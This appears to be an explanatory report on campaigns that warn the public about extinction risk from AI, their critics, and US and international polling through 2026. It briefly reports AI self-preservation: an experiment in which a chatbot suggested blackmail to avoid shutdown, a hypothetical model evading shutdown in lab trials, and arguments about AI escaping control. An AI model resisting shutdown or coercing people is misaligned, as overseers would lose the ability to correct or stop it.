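| January 2015 | Open letter on AI research | Research into how to avoid AI's pitfalls | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 signatures |
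| May 2023 | Extinction statement | That the world treat the risk as a priority | Hundreds of experts and executives |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An international halt to the race to superintelligence | No. 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | 134,015 signatures by June 2026 |
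| July 2026 | Statement by AI company employees | US support for tools to slow automated AI research | 1,171 signatures |
| Autumn 2026 | Video creators' pledge | A global slowdown through international agreements | Creators who claim over 300 million subscribers |

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories asked AI companies to pause, which no leading developer did, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

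Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement named no policy, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without promising anything. Some newspapers suspected them of seeking good publicity, or rules that would suit their own companies. Campaigners have still found the signatures useful, because they can now say that even the people building AI acknowledge the danger.

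The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further and called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. Governments would lift the ban only after scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and only with strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute says the statement is meant to create common knowledge, which exists when people hold a view and also know that many others hold it. A politician who privately worries about superintelligence risks less by speaking once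 she knows that many others share her worry.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement, has Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among its signatories. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make slowing down possible, because no company or country wants to stop alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down. MIRI made a similar request in 2024, asking governments and companies to build an "off-switch" while it campaigned for a full shutdown.

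The most widely seen warning was a resignation post with no organisation's petition attached. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a post that accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he urged other AI researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions". The post passed 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

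Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, since anger about data centres had prepared an audience by September. He adds that repeated exposure can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more credible than Sharma. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a stronger response than most earlier warnings had drawn from a senator, though still only a verbal one.

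### Paying for an audience

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April report describes a shift towards reaching the public through online videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, had received just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

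The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made during the fellowship deal with AI's effects on society. Some had covered romance novels or climate change. In France, CeSIA, whose head wrote the essay on political will, worked with nine YouTubers and reported that one video got more than 3.5 million views in a month.

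These figures measure reach, which is at most the first of the seven steps from a warning to a safer product. A view count doesn't show whether anyone believed the video or how many viewers were already worried. Even the person presenting the warning may not be convinced by it. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he took all the points of view seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

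MIRI also wrote that it was too early to judge its book's impact with confidence. Interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, had received millions of views by December 2025, and members of Congress had told MIRI that it influenced their thinking. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported that *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the same danger, sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, earning more than a typical documentary does in its whole run, but added that the film had not reached a critical mass.

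### What a communicator decides

Suppose a researcher finds that a model evades shutdown in 12 of 100 laboratory trials. She writes a paper describing the method, the rate and the limits of the test, which other researchers can judge. A communicator addressing people who will never read the paper has to make several choices that the researcher didn't face. The table shows how those choices might differ for two audiences.

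| | A member of Parliament | Viewers of a channel about work |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | A briefer who can answer technical questions | The channel's usual host |
| Example | Nobody programmed the model to evade shutdown | An office assistant that carries on after you tell it to stop |
| Request | Ask a minister whether companies must report such results | Write to your representative with the same question |
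| Uncertainty | It happened in 12 of 100 trials, and nobody knows the rate in ordinary use | It was a test, and most of the time the model did stop |

MIRI mainly addresses policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers and the general public. It still talks to technical experts too, partly because they are best able to catch its mistakes. The choice of messenger also matters, because messengers bring their own audiences. Janet Oganah, a fellow in Berkeley, talks about AI mainly in connection with jobs. About 70% of her viewers are women, many from the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups.

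Choosing an example is a form of framing, which means presenting an issue by stressing one aspect of it. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* contrasts framing with persuasion, which tries to change what someone believes and works badly on people who know the subject well. A PauseAI volunteer who hands out leaflets estimated that a quarter to half of the people who stopped to talk were open to the idea of extinction. Most of the others paid more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. MIRI now runs a daily news channel that also covers jobs and privacy, hoping that readers will later consider the larger risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also recommends starting with what the public already cares about, though it accepts that talk of extinction has worked on lawmakers.

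Examples can also mislead. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then found a detail deep in the research paper that gave him some basis for replacing "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million views. People who saw only the new title learned nothing about how artificial the experiment was.

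A request gives worried people something to do. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the UK Parliament, recalls a parliamentarian interrupting her briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that she now raises possible next steps much earlier.

She also advises briefers to state how certain they are of each claim and to admit when a question is outside their expertise, because politicians meet confident lobbyists all day. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, found that strangers didn't understand the field's jargon but became curious when he said, "I think we might all die." The word "might" is an honest way to express uncertainty in conversation, but it doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a number when he supported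 Coxon, putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. A number is more informative, but listeners also need to know that this one is his personal estimate.

### The dispute with those who prefer quiet persuasion

Many people who share these fears would still rather work through experts and officials. Some of them say that researchers, investors and governments already know about the problem, so involving a mass audience would only oversimplify the discussion. Elmore replies that campaigners only need to show what the public wants a law to achieve, and legislators can work out the details. She prefers "Pause AI" to "Regulate AI" because the second could mean almost anything. This works well for people who want a pause, but those who want licensed evaluators and incident reports have no two-word slogan that would work in the news.

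Insiders also fear losing access. If protesters annoy an AI company, it may stop cooperating with everyone who talks about safety, and clumsy newcomers could upset relationships in Washington. Elmore again draws on animal advocacy, where she thinks radicals often made it easier for moderates to get a meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worries more that safety advocates will be too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them. PauseAI's protests have so far been a weak test of either prediction. Elmore joined one outside Meta's San Francisco building in September 2023, which she discusses at length with Miles and jacobjacob in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. An organiser later put the usual attendance in that city at 25 to 40.

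Elmore concedes much of the worry about politicisation. Her nightmare is that Donald Trump says he wants to pause AI and his opponents reject the idea overnight. She sees no sure way to prevent this, but expects AI to become a partisan issue with or without campaigners, and recommends a coalition too broad for either party to own. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is an attempt to form such a coalition. Its endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and ControlAI. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy also endorsed it, nevertheless told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had polarised the field. In an exchange about *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one writer worried that a president's executive order on AI had made later laws harder to pass, while the other maintained that advocacy aimed at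 both parties does no harm. Both could be right, since an order from one president is not a bipartisan effort.

Critics expect a frightened public to demand blunt rules that obstruct useful work, but Elmore sees obstruction as much of the purpose. She notes that US agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, and that a few extra years would be "a godsend" if dangerous AI might be only five years away. She does take one technical objection seriously. If a pause limits computing power while training methods keep improving, the first big training run after it could produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. She suggests raising the permitted computing power on a fixed schedule to prevent this. Better drafting would not settle the disagreement, because her case will not reassure people who doubt that delay is valuable in itself.

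Warning the public can also harm technical work. One reader of MIRI's announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing research. MIRI replied that political efforts seemed very unlikely to work, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

### ControlAI's mixed approach

ControlAI takes the public message directly to lawmakers. Its staff brief them in person, as lobbyists would, but talk openly about extinction and ask them to publicly sign a statement. The UK statement cites the 2023 warning, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

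She reports holding 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with only their staff. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues. More than 100 had signed by February 2026. She also credits outside events, particularly the spread of sexualised deepfakes, so the briefings may not explain all of the growth.

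*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives fuller figures. It counts 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who had a meeting and had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% then signed. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group ControlAI staff helped to found, and most of their data came from ControlAI. The conversion rate is also weak evidence of how persuasive the briefings were, because politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence may already be inclined to worry about it.

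The comparison of nine campaigns places ControlAI's among the fastest, but that ranking depends on the start date and on which signatories are counted. It uses a start date of December 2024, three months after García Martínez says the briefings began. Roughly half of the Westminster signatories were members of the House of Lords, which leaves about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. However, it had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, while ControlAI began with no contacts and about three people working on Parliament.

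The same figures allow a rough comparison of the direct and public routes. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which are credited with 5 to 10 signatures, or at most one per thousand emails. Meetings with politicians who had not yet signed produced about one signature for every two politicians. But the emails used few of the campaign's resources, and García Martínez thinks messages from constituents also made MPs more willing to meet her.

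By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In Britain the signatures had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment that the Commons had not yet considered by early May. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings with AI companies and their supporters and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. The campaign has concentrated on backbenchers and members of the Lords, who can question ministers but cannot make them introduce a bill, so it still needs voters who would punish ministers for refusing.

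## The case against alarming the public

Some critics think people would be less safe if campaigners persuaded voters to punish ministers who ignore the risk of extinction from AI. Voters might forget the harms that AI already does, and companies might profit from the fear. Legislators might pass drastic laws against a danger that never arrives, and the public might give up hope or split along party lines. Some of these critics want much stricter rules for AI companies, while others want hardly any.

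### Attention to present harms

People who call extinction talk a distraction usually want more regulation. Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the debate in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. By his count, this has happened at least once a year since the pause letter. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that governance schemes nobody can design until the threatening system exists draw attention and funding away from job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power.

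Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

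| Effect of the extinction headlines on | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

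Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the asterisks mark only the results that held up after an adjustment for this. The extinction headlines reliably made AI seem more capable of catastrophe but did not reliably lower concern about anything else. The only worrying result was the drop of 0.42 in May. It narrowly missed the adjusted threshold, and the larger experiment in June found no such drop. In June, participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

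The ratings are an imperfect test of distraction because a participant can rate both risks nine out of ten but has limited time to campaign against them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

Even conclusive survey evidence about people's concerns would not show how institutions allocate money or legislative time. Suppose a legislative committee holds four hearings on AI a year. If two cover loss of control, only two are left for biased hiring software, however much voters worry about both. Alarm about extinction might instead persuade the chair to hold eight hearings. Which of these happens depends on the institution.

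Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs that concern about existential risk had distracted institutions from AI's other harms, and found few. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues excuse this on the grounds that international summits deal with global problems.

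Funding and public interest also held up. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In the Google search data that Swoboda and colleagues use, when searches about existential risk rose, searches for the League rose slightly and searches about copyright fell slightly. Most other topics showed no clear change.

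This evidence doesn't show how many laws on bias would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. The figures also stop in 2023 and 2024, long before the month Sinha complained about. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent loss of control, so a laboratory with one spare team has to choose between them. The claim that fear of extinction makes people care less about present harms looks weak, but the claim about scarce legislative time is unresolved.

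### Whose interests the warnings serve

In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Other critics suspect AI companies of wanting regulation that only they can afford to comply with. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Companies that warn about AI to avoid regulation should fight every bill, but those trying to shut out rivals should support bills that are expensive to comply with.

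Neither accusation bears directly on whether AI is dangerous. A motive affects only how much a speaker's word is worth as evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose an executive would be 80% likely to warn of extinction whether or not the danger were real, because the warning makes her product sound powerful. Her warning is then no evidence either way, so a listener who put the danger at 5% before she spoke should leave it at 5%, not lower it to 1%. Suppose also that a researcher would be 40% likely to resign in order to speak if the danger were real, and 10% likely if it were not. His resignation is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's 5% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Geoffrey Hinton's departure from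 Google in 2023, which he said left him free to criticise the company, was stronger evidence of danger than an executive's signature on the extinction statement. Hinton may still be mistaken, even if he is sincere.

According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), a good safety procedure disregards attacks on a messenger's character unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about risks, which would not fit with wanting the public to be afraid. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT can explain both the investment and the alarm.

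A company's support for a rule does not prove regulatory capture, since companies may also support good rules. Investigators would need the drafting record to see whether the company proposed the clause that hurts its rivals. They would also need to compare the cost of compliance for large and small developers with the safety the rule provides, and check whether fewer companies entered the market afterwards than in similar places without the rule.

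By that standard, SB 53 is a poor example of capture, because its heavier duties fall on established companies and spare newcomers with little revenue. Anthropic's leaked draft bill raises a different suspicion, because it would have lightened the company's own duties by allowing self-certified evaluators and overriding state laws. A better candidate for capture would be a licence for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because companies that sell access to closed models would lose free competitors. Some AI investors spent heavily in the 2026 elections against candidates who favoured strict rules, so those investors do not seem to expect to profit from such rules.

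### Whether the danger is overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject numerical estimates of the risk, think that fear of superintelligence leads to the wrong laws. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, instead compares AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies change the world slowly, because new methods have to be turned into products and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. A model that reads X-rays well does little for patients until a company has built a tool around it and hospitals have learned when to trust it. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, with people in control throughout and more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They call this the median outcome and give no probability for it.

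"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its dangers would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A law that left AI in the hands of a few licensed companies could deepen that inequality.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, develops the point by separating job loss from misuse. The paper argues that slow adoption protects jobs but doesn't protect anyone from a criminal, who can use a new model on the day of its release. For misuse, it proposes resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments would pay people to find flaws in school and hospital software, and would screen orders for synthetic DNA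 more carefully.

The alternative to resilience is to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the core techniques of AI are common knowledge and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments would have to keep tightening control until they decided what researchers could publish. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, at which the US government has been slow.

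Philosophers have also challenged the case for alarm. One of its main supports is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges arguments of this kind and notes that, if such doubts hold, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can still choose not to build it, and point out that the pause letter was an attempt to make that choice. They are less confident that people could switch the machine off later, because a superintelligence would by definition outplan them.

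On the burden of proof, Price replies to sceptics that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, engineers had warned that cold would damage its seals. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even that limit would mean 800 expected deaths, since eight billion lives are at stake. He recognises that tiny probabilities could be used to forbid almost anything, but answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

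This is a good argument for studying the danger, but a weaker one for any particular law. A remedy can also go badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that government power over what people may build and publish could permanently expand, and that the whole defence could suddenly collapse if training becomes cheap. Price's rule also applies to those fears.

Narayanan has since put a condition on the theory. The 2025 essay rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and the need to plan for one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers in July that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He said that people should take this possibility seriously but that he was not very worried about it. In September he went further, writing that human control could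 break down in a fully closed loop of this kind. He called the loop a more important and more workable target for regulation than computing power.

That condition no longer looks remote. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with AI itself probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern speed and scale, not direction. Their forecasts have also been too cautious. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

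Some evidence supports Narayanan too. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release products only moderately faster. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, concedes that he and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether work will still be recognisable in 2035. So the theory has been more accurate about the economy than about what models can do. Models' capabilities matter more for safety, because the slow pace at which institutions such as hospitals reorganise would not hold back an AI that escaped its developers' control.

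### Lost benefits and competition with China

The industry and its allies argue that caution can also do harm. When a rule delays a useful drug by a year, the patients who die in the meantime don't know that the rule played a part, so nobody campaigns on their behalf. *Radical Optionality* describes the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's proposal, "permissionless innovation", under which governments would enforce existing laws and help companies agree on voluntary standards. Newsom made a milder version of the argument in 2024 when he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden California's AI companies in a competitive world market.

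How much a rule delays the benefits of AI depends on what it requires. A company with $500 million in revenue can publish a safety framework without delaying any medicine, whereas an indefinite pause would postpone every benefit of more capable models. The objection that regulation delays benefits is therefore strong against PauseAI's proposal and very weak against SB 53.

Competition with China strengthens the objection, because a rule that binds only American companies may let a less careful rival take the lead. At the United Nations in September, President Trump told world leaders that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that adversaries can match the best models within months, which suggests that an American ban would gain little time, but also that an American lead would be short. Most campaigners for a pause want an international agreement for this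 reason, and in their July statement the employees asked for the tools to verify one.

Nature's editors argued in 2023 that talk of doomsday feeds the AI race, because governments that hear about an all-powerful machine may want to own it. Trump's speech is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence, since governments had economic and military reasons to compete in AI anyway.

### Fatalism, party politics and backlash

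Alarm may also fail to motivate people. *Humanity in the Age of AI* warns of "public paralysis", in which people accept present harms as the price of avoiding an apocalypse. Trippenbach and colleagues offer mortality avoidance, the tendency to turn away from thoughts of one's own death, as an explanation. In their message test, existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group. This result fits their explanation, but people may also have found the messages far-fetched or less relevant than their jobs and children.

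Neither work measured fatalism. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive a warning or not, ask whether they thought anything could still be done, and check weeks later who had acted. Hoes and Gilardi offer indirect evidence against numbness, since their participants kept worrying about immediate harms after reading about extinction. ControlAI's practice of telling lawmakers early what they can do would be a sensible precaution if despair is a real risk.

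Safety researchers worried before ChatGPT that AI risk would become a partisan issue. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists politicisation and the subject's resemblance to science fiction among the things that could leave society unable to discuss the danger. There was some reason to expect an unusual partisan split, though. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that conservative Americans were more wary of AI than liberals, although Republicans usually favour regulation less.

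The local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues became less divided by party over AI regulation as alarm grew. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support government regulation of AI in 2022, but by mid-2023, after the pause letter, most Republicans supported it too. If alarm polarised people, we would expect the opposite. However, ChatGPT is at least as likely a cause as the letter, and the officials were asked about regulation in general.

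Concern about AI still crossed party lines among national politicians in 2026. Ted Cruz, a Republican, voiced alarm after Coxon's post, and the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties. Politicians disagreed mostly about remedies, sometimes within the same party, as Republicans did over preemption. This shared concern could still break down as quickly as Elmore fears.

A backlash could be against AI or against the people who campaign about its risks. Narayanan spoke in July of a political backlash against AI and expected it to grow if his profession simply handed its work over to machines. Campaigners might welcome some of that anger, although people who are angry about jobs or data centres won't necessarily support safety tests. A backlash against campaigners would more likely follow a failed prediction. Coxon warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and many listeners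 will have missed the word "could". If that hasn't happened by 2030, they may trust the next warning less, even if the danger has grown.

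## What people believe about AI risk and where the beliefs come from

Campaigners expect that warning the public will lead people to demand safer AI, while their critics expect it to make people despair or split along party lines. Both predictions depend on what people already believe. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans said in polls that they were worried about AI and wanted more regulation of it. The reasons for these views are harder to establish, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to political parties or to grow up watching films about robots.

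### American opinion in late 2026

In late September, AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect workers.

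Fear of extinction is also common, at least in a weak form. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in total, when asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" But the question asks only about a possibility, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. Fear of AI causing extinction by itself, which motivates PauseAI and MIRI, is therefore less widespread than the 73% suggests.

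Support for regulation is broad. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, while 12% want less. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That question at least mentions a downside, though most respondents would not expect it to affect them personally.

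AI is still a low priority for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but respondents ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed, and the group probably did not want AI to rank last.

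Concern has also grown less steadily than headlines suggest. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

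Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was becoming famous and the pause letter appeared. The figure has hardly changed since, despite three more years of warnings and much better models. The 2026 survey took place in June, however, before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the alarm that followed in September.

### How the question changes the answer

Pew's figure of 9% of Americans feeling positive about AI is much lower than the result of an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 42% of them called AI good for society and 57% called it bad. A campaigner citing Pew and a company citing the October poll could therefore give very different accounts of how many Americans feel positive about AI, and both would be truthful.

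Most of the difference probably comes from Pew's middle option, which let people say they were equally concerned and excited. 37% chose it, whereas the October answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody in between. If the two questions were otherwise the same, about 33 of those 37 points would have gone to "good" and only about five to "bad" (the extra point is due to rounding). The comparison is imperfect because one question was about feelings and daily life and the other about society as a whole, but it suggests that ambivalent people may lean towards AI when they have to choose. The negative share differs much less, at 52% in Pew's poll and 57% in October's.

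*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026, including these two, and found more negative than positive answers in every one. Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random. Polls that anyone can join may be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3% did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

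Support for a pause depends just as much on how the question is worded. A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of American adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who accept a pause when a pollster proposes one seem to prefer a milder option when offered one.

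### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In a separate Ipsos comparison, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

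National averages of excitement say little about which laws people want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they showed participants pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which of the two they preferred. Each proposal had three features:

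- its aim was either innovation or safety;
- either the government or technology companies would be in charge;
- the rules would be either national or international.

One participant might have had to choose between safety rules that companies run internationally and innovation rules that a government runs at home. Researchers could learn little from her choice alone, because any of the three differences might have decided it. But they varied the features at random over thousands of such pairs, so the safety proposals were, on average, the same in other respects as the innovation proposals. If the safety proposals won more often, the aim was the reason. In this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, people cannot simply approve of everything, as they can in an ordinary poll.

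Proposals that aimed at safety won about 56% of the time, and those that aimed at innovation about 44%. Government control and international rules each raised a proposal's chance of winning by only about three percentage points. The preference for safety was much the same whether the proposals dealt with AI in the workplace, in policing or in war.

| | Aim | Who is in charge | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
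| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| China | Leaning to safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

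The last column shows that support for international rules was missing in the United States and China. This is a problem for campaigners who want a treaty to halt frontier AI, because such a treaty would achieve little without those two countries.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy, especially in the United States, does not match what citizens want. The experiment only partly supports this. The proposals mentioned no downside to "safety", such as a delayed medicine or a lost factory, and participants still chose the innovation proposal more than four times in ten. They also rated every kind of proposal above the middle of a seven-point scale, which suggests that many would accept almost any regulation. The samples matched each population by age, gender and education, but such quotas are less reliable than random recruitment for getting a representative sample.

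### Dread, novelty and the news

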